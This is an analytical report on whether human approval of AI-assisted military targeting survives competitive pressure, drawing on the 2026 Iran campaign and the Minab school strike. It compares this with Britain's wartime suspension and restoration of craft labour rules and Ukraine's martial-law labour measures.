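The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software program that combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how they used it to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

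That is an average of one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every three and a half minutes for the rest of the month. Each decision could have taken longer, because many teams work at once and planners can prepare targets before a war starts.

Maven seems to save time largely by reducing clerical work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff had moved detections by hand between eight or nine separate systems, KTVZ reported. Maven combines the work in one program, where planners click, drag and drop, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that hours or days of planning now take minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in remarks that Democracy Now! broadcast that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

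If Cooper is right, an army can speed up enormously and still keep a person at the point of decision. But automating everything else puts more pressure on that person. Suppose, using invented numbers, that planning a strike used to take six hours and approving it took ten minutes. Cutting the approval to one minute would have shortened the whole process by only about 2%, too little for anyone to bother. If planning now takes five minutes, the same cut shortens the process by 60%. The approval still takes ten minutes, but it is now the slowest step, and any commander in a hurry will notice it.

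It is unclear how much the extra speed helped in Iran. The standard military argument is that the side that observes, decides and acts faster has the advantage. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants more safeguards, accepts in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that shorter decision cycles materially affect tactical outcomes. Early strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, and a target like that may have moved an hour later.

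The rest of the campaign supports the argument less. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but in late November Iran was still striking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". An army that runs out of targets before it wins could have approved them more slowly without losing much. Still, one campaign can't show that speed never decides a war. The first day might matter much more against an enemy with equally fast weapons.

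### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. The attack killed more than 150 people, including about 120 children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). Iranian state media reported a higher death toll.

The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school in Iran. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door, which American forces were attacking. Officers at Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officers are expected to check such data against current imagery, according to the same report as reprinted in Oman Observer's *U.S.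 at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Semafor adds that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance at the site, but that military experts did not know whether anyone had asked for a comparison.

Years before the Minab school strike, an intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In July, three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

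The investigators gave Central Command their findings in April. An official blamed the delay that followed on years of failures and several layers of possible missteps, according to the CNN report on KEYT. The Pentagon had still not published the findings in late November. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

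Nobody has shown that AI picked the school, but the military investigators did examine whether AI models or other software were to blame. Accounts of the software's role differ. The New York Times report says that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven but did not directly create targets. The Decoder says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and Air Force Times says it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Semafor's sources blame people, and CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* considers outdated intelligence the more likely cause.

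Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but turned it into operational decisions at unprecedented speed, which left fewer opportunities to verify it. This is plausible but unproven. The database had been wrong for years, and a slow planner who trusted it would have made the same error without AI. Proving the argument would require evidence that officials ignored the warnings because they were short of time, and only the unpublished inquiry is likely to contain it.

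The missing check would have caused little military disadvantage. If comparing old and new pictures took half an hour per target (again an invented figure), fifty analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. The United States chose when to start the war, and the target was a building that could not move. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) accordingly calls the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that an army cannot excuse such a failure by citing a shortage of time that it deliberately created.

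The Minab case suggests that a military can drop a useful check even when competition gives it little reason to. Iran would have gained no advantage if work on the target list had taken another day, so the case is poor evidence that rivalry forces armies to give up human checks.

### Approval in seconds

If Cooper's description holds for every strike, a person approved the attack on the school, so the attack would satisfy a rule that requires human approval. On 16 September 2026, witnesses at a congressional hearing in Washington told members that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their concern that targeting could outpace people's ability to check it.

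The time people spend reviewing each strike can shrink even while the army follows an order that a person must approve every one. Suppose twenty reviewers, each working a twelve-hour shift, have to approve 1,000 targets a day. They can spend about fourteen minutes on each. If better software produces 10,000 targets a day and the army adds no reviewers, they have about 86 seconds for each.

Extra minutes also help little if the reviewer sees only what the system supplies. A file with coordinates, a recommended weapon and a draft legal justification can be consistent and still rely on an old map. Semafor makes this point about Minab, where reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. Rejecting such a file also takes more work than approving it, because the reviewer has to find a reason instead of just clicking once. These conditions encourage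 automation bias, which Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, warned about on Democracy Now!

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One anonymous officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising an attack, mostly to make sure that the person was a man. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. No public record settles the matter, but the officer's account of the 20 seconds and the army's account of its rules could both be true, because officers may not have followed the rules.

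Records could settle such disputes if armies kept them. In February 2024 an American airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Around that time a Central Command official said the military was using computer vision (software that recognises objects in images) to find possible threats. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence, quoted in Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. When The Independent and Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths, asked about the strike, a spokesperson replied that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific airstrikes.

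A military that can't tell whether AI took part in a strike is unlikely to know how far the person who approved it relied on AI. Its leaders can sincerely promise that humans always decide, but neither they nor Congress can find out how much judgment those humans exercise in practice. This also makes it hard to measure the competitive disadvantage of requiring human approval, which is close to zero for an army whose approvals take 20 seconds.

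### When human judgment helps

So far the human has appeared only as a cost. Many soldiers disagree, and some of their best evidence comes from mistakes.

In August 2009, US Army Ranger Ray Ramos and his platoon were twenty hours into a firefight in the Afghan mountains. Intercepted radio calls suggested that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) nevertheless argues that people should keep making such decisions.

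The story seems to support the other side, because an experienced officer with good information got it wrong. Ramos grants that software that compared the reports and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Ramos would still let machines inform the decision but not make it, because ground combat is full of deception and ambiguity. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb. A soldier judges intent from behaviour and context, but Ramos argues that a computer only matches patterns. Ramos expects autonomy to work better in the air and on the open sea, where fewer things can be mistaken for a target.

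Ramos's argument is weak where it asserts that AI can never learn this kind of judgment, because confident claims about what computers can't do have often turned out wrong. It is stronger as a description of current weapons. If they misread a crowded street, an army that removes its soldiers' judgment will shoot more of the wrong people, including its own.

Time pressure also damages human judgment. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew within range of enemy aircraft. Putting a person in the decision does little good if that person is rushed and has too much to take in.

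Machines have failed in a similar setting. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the batteries' procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. That procedure makes sense during a heavy missile attack, when waiting can be fatal. But Iraq fired few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft, so taking longer to check a target would often have been worth the risk. Any comparison of human and automated decisions should count these losses as well as the seconds that automation saves.

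Senior officers tend to want both the speed and the human decision. Retired general Joseph Votel supports AI in target selection because it can search far more data than people can. Retired lieutenant general David Deptula, who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports an attack and AI that controls it. Their view suggests that not every competent soldier wants to remove the human, though neither man is still responsible for winning wars.

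Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, puts less weight on who decides. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that copies existing procedures can speed up the same mistakes. His remedy is to check the results afterwards and to ask for software that helps prevent harm, which militaries rarely do. Some experts quoted in The Decoder likewise want AI to cross-check target lists.

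A program that compared every target with public maps of schools would probably have helped in Minab. It would need no extra reviewers and wouldn't make the mistakes that bored reviewers make. But it would also weaken the military reason for keeping people in the decision, such as the analyst who noticed the changes in Minab. Anyone who wants soldiers involved so that they can refuse an unlawful order would still want them there, but would have to accept the drawbacks.

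### Which tasks carry the penalty

The cost of human involvement varies too much by task for a single figure to be meaningful. In the table, cost means what an army loses by keeping a person in the decision, compared with a rival that doesn't.

| Task | Cost of keeping the person | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a fixed building before a planned attack | Small | The target stays where it is |
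| Choosing a target for a drone with a working link | Small | One commander in a crew of three to six |
| Steering a drone by hand through jamming | Large | Success falls from 70–80% to 10–20% |
| Finding targets beyond the reach of the link | Probably large | Nobody is connected when the target appears |
| Approving each shot at a salvo of missiles | Large | The missiles arrive before a person can answer |
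| Telling fighters from civilians at close range | Unknown, perhaps negative | Machines may make more mistakes |
| Approving each target in a mass drone attack | Unknown | No army has yet shown what full autonomy would add |

The large penalties are real, but an army can deal with two of them without giving up the human decision altogether. A drone can steer itself to a target that a person chose, and a commander can decide when to switch on a missile defence system that then fires by itself. Keeping a human decision is harder when a weapon hunts for targets out of contact with its operator, because a person can only set the area, the time and the kind of target in advance.

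Answering this question for close combat and mass attacks would require knowing how many targets human reviewers reject, how many of those rejections are correct, and how much harm the delay causes. A reviewer who rejects one target in six, and is usually right, saves ammunition and lives, while one who approves everything in 20 seconds adds very little delay but hardly any protection.

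## What happened to British labour rules in the two world wars, and did they return?

In both world wars, the British government suspended craft union rules that fixed who had to do a job and how many people it took. This is the closest historical precedent for withdrawing a human-involvement rule under competitive pressure. Both suspensions came with a pledge to restore the rules. The law enforced the first pledge for about a year, and in 1950 Parliament indefinitely postponed fulfilling the second.

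### Who could work a machine

In 1919 Sir Robert Horne, the minister of labour, listed the pre-war rules when he asked the House of Commons to restore them (*Restoration of Pre War Practices No 3*, in Hansard, the official record of debates). He said they determined which class of worker could operate a particular machine, how much output an employer could expect from it, and where one trade's work ended and another's began. Some kept women and boys out of certain processes, and others restricted overtime, night work and Sunday work. *Law as a Bargaining Weapon* (Rubin, 1989) also mentions apprenticeship rules and closed-shop agreements, under which an employer could hire only union members.

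Hardly any of these rules were law. They were customs that the men in a workshop defended by threatening to strike. After the engineers lost the lockout of 1897–98, the settlement gave employers the right to choose who worked their machines, so the customs survived mainly where the union was strong enough to insist on them.

J. R. Clynes, a Labour MP who had taken part in the wartime negotiations for the unions, told the Commons that workers wanted such rules because, in their experience, the harder a man worked, the less he earned for each thing he made. If an employer pays a shilling (twelve pence) per piece, a man who makes ten pieces a day earns ten shillings. If he speeds up and makes fifteen, and the employer then cuts the rate to eight pence, he still earns ten shillings for 50% more work. Limits on output and on who could use a machine protected workers from this.

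The same limits hampered the production of shells, which are all alike and which an army needs in huge numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a skilled turner takes an hour to machine a shell, but only ten minutes of that work requires his skill. Working alone for ten hours, he makes ten shells. If he does only the skilled part and five newcomers do the rest, together they make sixty. Output per person is still ten shells, but output per turner is six times as high. The rule therefore has little effect on output when turners are plentiful but reduces it greatly when they are scarce.

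### The shortage of 1915

By the summer of 1915 engineering and munitions workers were very scarce, because the army had accepted volunteers whatever their trade. According to Chris Wrigley's article on British labour in 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, about 20% of engineers and 24% of chemical and explosives workers had enlisted by July. In June the engineering industry had 48,000 fewer workers than before the war, and munitions factories were some 14,000 workers short.

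The government had therefore caused part of the shortage. Wrigley thinks that demand for munitions was so high that skilled men would have been scarce anyway, but that the unions would have had to give up less if the government had controlled recruitment better. Conscription, which let the government keep men in essential jobs, began only in January 1916.

In the autumn of 1914, employers and unions failed to agree on changes. Early in 1915 they reached a limited agreement on shells and fuses, on the understanding that the unions' restrictions would return after the war. On 17 March, David Lloyd George, then chancellor of the exchequer, called union leaders to the Treasury to negotiate a much broader agreement.

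The result was the Treasury Agreement. The Spectator (1915) summarised its main points a week later. The union leaders would recommend that their members stop striking on munitions work, send disputes to arbitration and relax their rules. In return, the government would make its contractors promise that any departure from pre-war practice "shall only be for the period of the War", and bringing in women and semi-skilled men would not lower the rates of pay.

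Not everyone signed. The miners' representatives walked out on the first day, according to *Wartime revolution in trade union conditions*, a history by the TUC, the national federation of unions. The Amalgamated Society of Engineers, whose members had the most to lose, held out for a separate agreement. A cable from London dated 25 March, reprinted in Papers Past's *Strain on Operatives*, describes its terms. The government would limit the profits of firms on war work, so that the gains from relaxing the rules went to the state rather than shareholders. It would also certify on request that a job was war work, and after the war it would use its influence to restore the old conditions.

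### From an agreement to a law

The leaders could only recommend the agreement, and output did not rise fast enough. The Munitions of War Act of 2 July 1915 gave the suspension legal force. It banned strikes and lockouts and made arbitration compulsory in munitions work. A worker who wanted to leave an essential job needed a certificate from the employer. Special courts called munitions tribunals punished lateness and other breaches of workshop discipline.

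The Act also repeated that the changes would last only for the war, and it required employers to record every departure from custom. Many customs were unwritten, so without a record an employer could deny after the war that a particular machine had ever belonged to a particular trade.

The government seldom used its full powers against strikers. According to 1914-1918-online, the tribunals convicted only 1,006 people of striking in their first year and collected £1,365 in fines, or about 27 shillings each. When miners in South Wales struck in July 1915, Lloyd George conceded most of their demands because the country could not do without coal. The suspension of the rules thus depended heavily on the workers' consent, which is largely why the pledge to restore the rules was valuable.

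### Dilution and the resistance to it

Factories then split skilled jobs into parts and gave the easier parts to less skilled workers, many of them women, a practice known as "dilution". Kozak's *Women Munition Workers During the First World War* describes how the government and employers subdivided the work, installed automatic and semi-automatic machines and ran intensive training schemes. Women came to do semi-skilled and some skilled work that people before the war would have thought entirely beyond them.

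Between July 1914 and July 1918, the number of men in engineering, excluding ordnance factories, rose by 23% and the number of women by 670%. Horne found records of 30,000 to 40,000 departures from custom, and the list was incomplete. Three-quarters of them involved women working machines that only men had worked before, or changes such as boys doing men's jobs and piece rates replacing time rates.

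Skilled men resisted, most famously in the shipyards and engineering works along the Clyde, around Glasgow. Conservative craftsmen who wanted to protect their trade joined socialists who objected that the state was restricting workers while private firms made huge profits. Historians disagree about the extent of the resistance. Communist writers and some later scholars saw a rank-and-file revolt against both the government and the union leadership. Alastair Reid, who studied shipbuilding, replied that dilution was contentious only on the Clyde and that historians had exaggerated its importance. Wrigley takes a middle position, which recognises militant shop stewards in Sheffield and Coventry but rejects the idea of a revolutionary crisis.

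The largest protest came in May 1917, when 200,000 engineers in most of the main industrial centres stopped work and the country lost 1.5 million working days. Wrigley (2023), in *The Lloyd George Coalition Governments*, traces part of the anger to the government's plan to extend dilution from munitions to private work. Engineers had given up their rules to beat Germany, and they did not see why a firm with ordinary commercial orders should benefit.

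The government arrested seven strike leaders, then dropped the charges when they accepted a settlement. According to a newspaper report that a Labour MP later read to the Commons (Hansard, 1942), Winston Churchill, the new minister of munitions, would drop the dilution clause from his bill and abolish the leaving certificates. So the craft rules gave way in arms factories but partly survived in ordinary trade, where less depended on them. The withdrawal version of the claim predicts this pattern, although a strike, not a lack of commercial competition, saved the rules in ordinary trade.

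It is harder to say how much the country gained by suspending the rules. Horne told the Commons that victory would have been impossible without the extra output, but he was asking members to reward the unions for their sacrifice, so he had a strong reason to make that sacrifice sound large. The growth in the number of women workers is better evidence, because factories could hardly have taken on so many newcomers under the old rules.

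### The Act of 1919

Lloyd George, by now prime minister, repeated the pledge to employers and unions shortly after the armistice of November 1918. A joint committee of the two then spent months on the details. Hansard (1919) records that in February 1919 an MP, citing unrest in many parts of the country, asked what the government had done about the pledge. The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act became law on 15 August.

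The Act gave employers two months to restore any custom they had dropped because of the war, and then required them to keep it for one year. A factory that had opened during the war had to adopt the customs of the most similar older establishments. An employer who failed to comply faced a fine of £25 a day, after a week's notice from whoever complained. The munitions tribunals, which had disciplined workers during the war, stayed open to hear the cases.

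One MP asked why Parliament should pass a law to restore rules that had never had a legal basis. Horne answered that the government had pledged to restore them and had no other way to compel employers to honour the pledge. Clynes said more bluntly that the unions did not trust employers to do so voluntarily.

Even the Act's supporters hoped it would have little effect on output. Horne assured the Commons that it did not mean a return to customs that held down production, because Britain now owed foreign countries £1.5 billion and had to export more to pay the interest. James Seddon, who had also signed the Treasury Agreement for the unions, supported the bill but wanted it to fall out of use as soon as possible. He feared that a full return to pre-war practice would leave British industry far behind competitors such as the United States and Japan. Parliament therefore knew of the competitive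 penalty when it voted for the rules.

Gerry Rubin's reading of the Act explains this. A legal right to the old customs was valuable to a union even if it did not want all of them back, because the Act let the union and an employer agree to modify the duty to restore them, and the union could ask for something in return. Suppose an employer saved £30 a week (an invented figure) by keeping semi-skilled workers on a row of lathes. Without the union's consent, the fines for a six-day week could reach £150, so the employer would gladly pay part of the £30 in higher wages to get that consent. Rubin quotes a speaker in the Glasgow Herald who looked on the pre-war conditions with "loathing and disgust" and wanted to barter them for something better.

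### What came back, and for how long

Most of the evidence suggests that employers restored the customs, at least formally. G. D. H. Cole, a historian and adviser to the unions, wrote that employers took the easiest course after the unions' vigorous wartime campaign. A historian of Weir's, a Glasgow engineering firm, claimed that employers in the west of Scotland returned to old methods to avoid a fight with their skilled men, and so put themselves at a disadvantage against foreign rivals. Rubin notes that other historians disagree with this account.

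There were few formal complaints. A study of the Clyde valley counted 25. In a Yorkshire case, the tribunal fined Smith, Barker & Willson £50, the maximum for two days, after the union had gone to appeal. Other cases went against the unions. One Scottish appeal judgment troubled the ministry's permanent secretary, who wrote that it "certainly is not in harmony with the promises" the government had made. The small number of complaints could mean that employers obeyed, that unions traded their rights away, or that unions had lost faith in the tribunals.

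The unions could press their claims in 1919 because the war had made them stronger. Their total membership had grown by 44%, and membership in metals and engineering had more than doubled. Skilled men had lost control of the machines but kept their bargaining power, because the factories needed every one of them.

That advantage did not last. Horne told the Commons in February 1920 that the Act's penalties would mostly end after October, according to Hansard (1920). The post-war boom ended at about that time, and unemployment rose steeply. In 1922 the engineering employers locked the union out in a dispute over who controlled the workshop, and won. Rubin traces that lockout's background partly to the arguments over restoration. The Labour MP who read out the newspaper report in 1942 remembered losing a pound a week in wages and said that engineers "got few benefits" from the 1919 Act.

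The customs had thus been legally suspended for a little over four years and then legally protected for one. The protection expired under a time limit that the unions' own representatives had accepted, and a slump then weakened the customs. Neither the time limit nor the slump had much to do with military rivalry. Foreign commercial competition may have encouraged the employers, but mass unemployment would have helped them defeat the union even without it.

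### The women who had to leave

Restoring the rules took jobs from the people who had filled in during the war. Kozak notes that the men agreed to dilution after the government promised to reinstate their position, whereas women went into war work with no guarantee that they would keep their jobs, find others or be compensated.

Horne said in a written answer in Hansard (1919) that a very large share of the "diluted labour" had already left by July 1919. The Act obliged employers to dismiss most of the rest, male or female, unless the union agreed otherwise. His successor, Thomas Macnamara, confirmed in Hansard (1920) that where women had replaced men contrary to custom, "the women are to be replaced by men".

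Several MPs tried to protect the women. Edward Wood, a Conservative, had received figures showing that 792,000 women worked in the affected trades in July 1918, only 450,000 of them as direct replacements for men. He argued that women were willing to stand aside for returning soldiers but resented a law that barred them from a trade because of their sex. Another member proposed an amendment that no woman should be barred because of her sex from work she was qualified to do. Hansard (1919) records that the Speaker would not take it because he thought it would negate the whole bill.

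He had a point, because much of what the old customs did was keep women off certain machines. Horne insisted that the Act did not apply to industries that were new since 1914, which left some work open to women. Kozak finds that more women worked in repetitive engineering jobs after the war than before it, but this increase continued a pre-war trend, and the jobs made little use of the skills many women had learned.

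The Act affected disabled ex-servicemen as well as women. In February 1920 an MP reported that a tribunal had fined an employer for hiring them, although he paid them more than the union rate. Horne replied that the government could not amend an Act that fulfilled its pledge to the unions, but said he hoped other unions would not behave in the same way.

### The pledge of 1942

The engineers' rules survived several years of rearmament before the Second World War. In June 1936 their union told its officials to oppose all dilution, and strikes over it followed in the aircraft industry. When ministers opened talks in 1938, the unions demanded a legal guarantee that the old rules would return. The talks collapsed as unemployment rose. A deal came in August 1939, days before the war, but by January 1940 the industry had reported only 410 agreements under it, covering 1,600 workers.

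Britain was by then in a deadly arms race, so the slow progress is some evidence that a burdensome rule can survive competition for a while. The unions were only partly responsible for the delay. Many managers did not want the trouble of reorganising their factories, and officials suspected that some used the unions as an excuse. Some skilled engineers were also out of work, which made dilution less urgent. The rules were also weaker than they looked. In 1938 the Ministry of Labour advised moving semi-skilled men up to skilled jobs without drawing the unions' attention to it.

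Large-scale dilution began in 1941, and the Restoration of Pre-War Trade Practices Act followed in February 1942. Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour and a former union leader, had learned from the 1919 law and closed some of its gaps.

| | Act of 1919 | Act of 1942 |
|---|---|---|
| When employers must restore the practice | Within two months of the Act | Within two months of the end of the war, on a date set by the minister |
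| How long they must keep it | One year | Eighteen months |
| Who decides disputes | Munitions tribunal | Arbitrators, then a magistrates' court if the employer ignores the award |
| Who can waive the duty | Employer and union by agreement | Employer and the union whose custom it was, in writing |
| When the duty took effect | October 1919 | No date set by the end of 1950 |

Bevin chose eighteen months because refitting large factories for peacetime work could take up to a year. According to Hansard, he aimed to steady the position for that period, after which employers and unions would bargain as usual. He did not promise that the old rules would return permanently. His most careful safeguard, in the fourth row of the table, was that only the people who had built up a custom could waive it, so an employer could not get a waiver from a more obliging union.

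MPs still found the bill weak. One called the fine of £25 a day tiny, because it was the same as in 1919 and an employer could earn it back in minutes by continuing a single operation. The same MP, a craft unionist, doubted that any Act could restore the old position once new machines and methods had replaced it.

The fines never mattered because the government kept postponing the end of the "war period", which would have started the two months. In December 1946 the minister of labour, George Isaacs, said he would end the period in December 1947 (Hansard, 1946). The prime minister, Clement Attlee, later announced that the government had put the date off to the end of 1948 (Hansard, 1948). After that, the government postponed it a year at a time.

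In November 1950 Isaacs introduced a bill to end the yearly postponements. Hansard (1950) records him saying that women were still doing what had been men's work in engineering and passenger transport, and that the diluted labour was still in the factories and had joined the unions. He saw "absolutely no desire or intention on either side" to go back. Malcolm McCorquodale, an opposition spokesman, said the bill put restoration into cold storage and hoped it would stay there until the practices passed into oblivion.

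Both sides of industry had agreed to every postponement, so this was not a broken promise. The unions had good reason to agree. McCorquodale observed that such practices existed because workers feared unemployment, and in 1950 there was hardly any. The people whom restoration would have pushed out were also now union members, whereas most women in 1919 had not been.

But the unions also gave up an automatic right that they might have needed later. Under the 1942 Act, the duty to restore their practices would have arisen when the government's emergency powers ran out. The 1950 Act removed that deadline and left the date to the government, so the unions could only ask for restoration. When McCorquodale asked what would happen if the unions wanted their practices back and the employers did not, Isaacs replied only that he would have to consider it.

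### Higgs and the ratchet

The American economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments take on new powers in a war or depression and give up only some of them afterwards. Government remains larger than it would have been without the crisis, partly because people have grown used to what it does. The next crisis starts from this higher level, so government power ratchets up over time.

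The British record after 1918 fits Higgs's argument only loosely. The government ended compulsory arbitration and, according to the TUC, set up a permanent Industrial Court that heard disputes only if both sides agreed. Employers' duty to restore the customs began within a year of the armistice. This was a large retreat, but Higgs's argument allows for one after a crisis, so the case does not refute it.

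The second war supports his argument better. The order that restricted strikes stayed in force until 1951, and ministers used emergency legislation to extend the "war period" for five years after the fighting ended. Each extension meant that changes made in peacetime counted as wartime departures, and so fell under a duty that Parliament had meant only for the war. Isaacs gave this as a reason for the 1950 bill.

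However, Higgs wrote about state power, and most of these rules belonged to unions. A government can give up all its emergency powers without workshops returning to their old practices. This largely happened after 1945. Women stayed on the machines without ministers forcing them to, because employers, unions and the women themselves had adapted to the new arrangement and nobody with enough influence wanted to undo it. For someone worried about lost human involvement, this is less comforting than Higgs's version, because abolishing the emergency power would not bring the old practice back.

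The United States also suspended a labour rule during the first war. A law of 1912 limited workers on most federal contracts to eight hours a day. In March 1917, a month before the country entered the war, Congress let the president suspend the limit in a national emergency if employers paid time and a half for the extra hours. President Woodrow Wilson used the power that spring. Employers could then legally require a ten-hour day, but it cost them eleven hours' pay, 10% more than ten hours at the ordinary rate.

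The limit returned after the war, but the power to suspend it remained in law, and Franklin Roosevelt used it again as the country rearmed in 1940 and 1941. This is close to what Higgs describes. But the limit was on working hours, like those Ukraine has relaxed under martial law, so the case is only indirect evidence about rules that require human involvement.

### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

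Dilution replaced one group of people with another. The newcomers could strike, join a union and refuse orders, so the country depended on its workers as much as before and in some ways more. The pledge of 1915 still mattered four years later because the unions could still cause trouble. If software had taken over the machines, the skilled men would have lost their bargaining power along with their jobs. People replaced in this way would have much less power to enforce the same promise.

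The labour rules also had a different purpose. The union wanted to protect the turner's livelihood, not the quality of the shells, and the turner did not check anyone's decisions. Unions could therefore trade the rules for higher wages without defeating the rules' purpose. A rule that an officer must approve a military strike protects the people the strike might harm, who have no part in any bargain between the officer and the army. Bevin's safeguard has no obvious equivalent there, because those people have no organisation that could refuse a waiver or demand that the rule return.

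In other respects the comparison is closer than it seems, because the craftsmen were competing with machines as well as with the women who ran them. Much of dilution was mechanisation, since semi-automatic machines let employers use people who had not served an apprenticeship. Kozak observes that when women did especially good work, others credited the new machinery rather than the women's skill.

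Restoration would also be harder after a long suspension. The skilled men of 1919 had mostly spent the war working beside the newcomers or fighting in France, and still knew their trade. The two months Parliament allowed employers were enough to dismiss a machine operator and bring back a turner, but training a new turner took years. An office that had left its decisions to software for fifteen years might have nobody who remembered how to make them.

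## How are labour protections suspended on security grounds today?

Most of the labour rules that governments suspend today limit hours, guarantee leave or let unions bargain. Unlike the British engineers' customs, these rules do not reserve any task for a person, so their suspension is mainly evidence of how emergency measures start and end. Ukraine relaxed such protections during a full-scale invasion, while the United States removed bargaining rights from most of its federal workforce on national security grounds when it was not at war.

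### Ukraine's law of March 2022

Ukraine declared martial law on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded. Its constitution allows the state to restrict the rights to work, strike and rest under martial law, and a separate statute bans strikes while it lasts. Law 2136-IX of 15 March 2022 then set special rules for every employee in the country. *Comments on the 15th National Report* (2025), by the Ukrainian Parliament Commissioner for Human Rights, describes many of these rules.

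| Measure | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Working week of up to 60 hours instead of 40 | Staff at critical infrastructure | Until martial law ends |
| Weekly rest of 24 hours instead of 42; no cap on overtime; no public holidays | All employees | Until martial law ends |
| Refusal of any leave except social leave, such as maternity leave | Staff at critical infrastructure | Until martial law ends |
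| Paid annual leave of only 24 days | Anyone entitled to more, if the employer chooses | Until martial law ends, but the missing days may come back unpaid |
| Suspension of the employment contract | Employees whom the war prevents from working | Since June 2025, 90 days, or longer if both sides agree |
| Suspension of parts of a collective agreement | Employees under the agreement, if the employer chooses | Until martial law ends |

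Employers can also dismiss someone who is off sick or on holiday, and they no longer have to give two months' notice before changing pay or working conditions.

Under Ukrainian law, "critical infrastructure" includes power stations and railways, but also food supply, health care, banking, telecommunications, the chemical industry and some research, so the 60-hour week can apply to a large part of the workforce. Staff already entitled to a week shorter than 40 hours can work at most 40.

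Pay rises in proportion to the extra hours, so an employee who works 60 hours instead of 40 earns 50% more. Ukrainian employers therefore have less reason to go back to shorter days than American employers had in 1917, when they paid time and a half for extra hours.

### Too few workers and too little work

Ukraine's essential services had too few workers because the army had conscripted many and others had fled. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, estimated that about 1.6 million refugees had held jobs in Ukraine before the invasion, roughly a tenth of the workforce.

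Longer hours help with a shortage of this kind. Suppose a power company must staff ten control-room posts day and night, a total of 1,680 hours a week. That takes 42 operators working 40 hours each but only 28 working 60, so the company can lose a third of its operators to the army and still fill every post. Relaxing a limit on hours can thus reduce the pressure to replace people with machines, whereas relaxing a rule that a person must be at the controls would increase it.

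Elsewhere there was too little work. Fighting had destroyed some factories, others were in occupied territory, and power cuts stopped many more. The National Bank of Ukraine put unemployment at 25–26% in 2022. A firm whose workshop has been destroyed has no work for its staff and perhaps no money to pay them. Suspending the contract lets both sides stop performing it without ending it, so the employee keeps a job to return to and the employer doesn't have to pay wages in the meantime.

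Employers' power to suspend parts of collective agreements on their own is harder to explain. An employer with plenty of orders can use it, as can one that says it can no longer afford benefits it promised before the war, and the union can't strike in response. Employers may also stop paying the contributions to union activities that they owed before.

Britain's unions got a pledge to restore prewar working practices in 1915 because the government needed their consent and feared their strikes. Ukraine's unions have much less to bargain with. In an earlier case, a government had kept emergency measures in force for many years, and the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association found that martial law was by then incompatible with the full exercise of trade union rights.

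### Nobody complains about the 60-hour week

The Ombudsperson asked how the longer week had worked in practice. The state labour inspectorate had found no violations of the 60-hour limit between 2022 and 2025. Ukraine's two main union federations said they had received no complaints from workers about the longer week, and neither had the Ombudsperson.

This could mean that employers respect the limit or seldom use the longer week. The unions had no reason to protect employers, so their answer is somewhat credible. But the cabinet suspended labour inspections in March 2022. Parliament let inspectors resume work that July, but only through unscheduled visits to check compliance with the wartime law, look for undeclared workers and examine dismissals.

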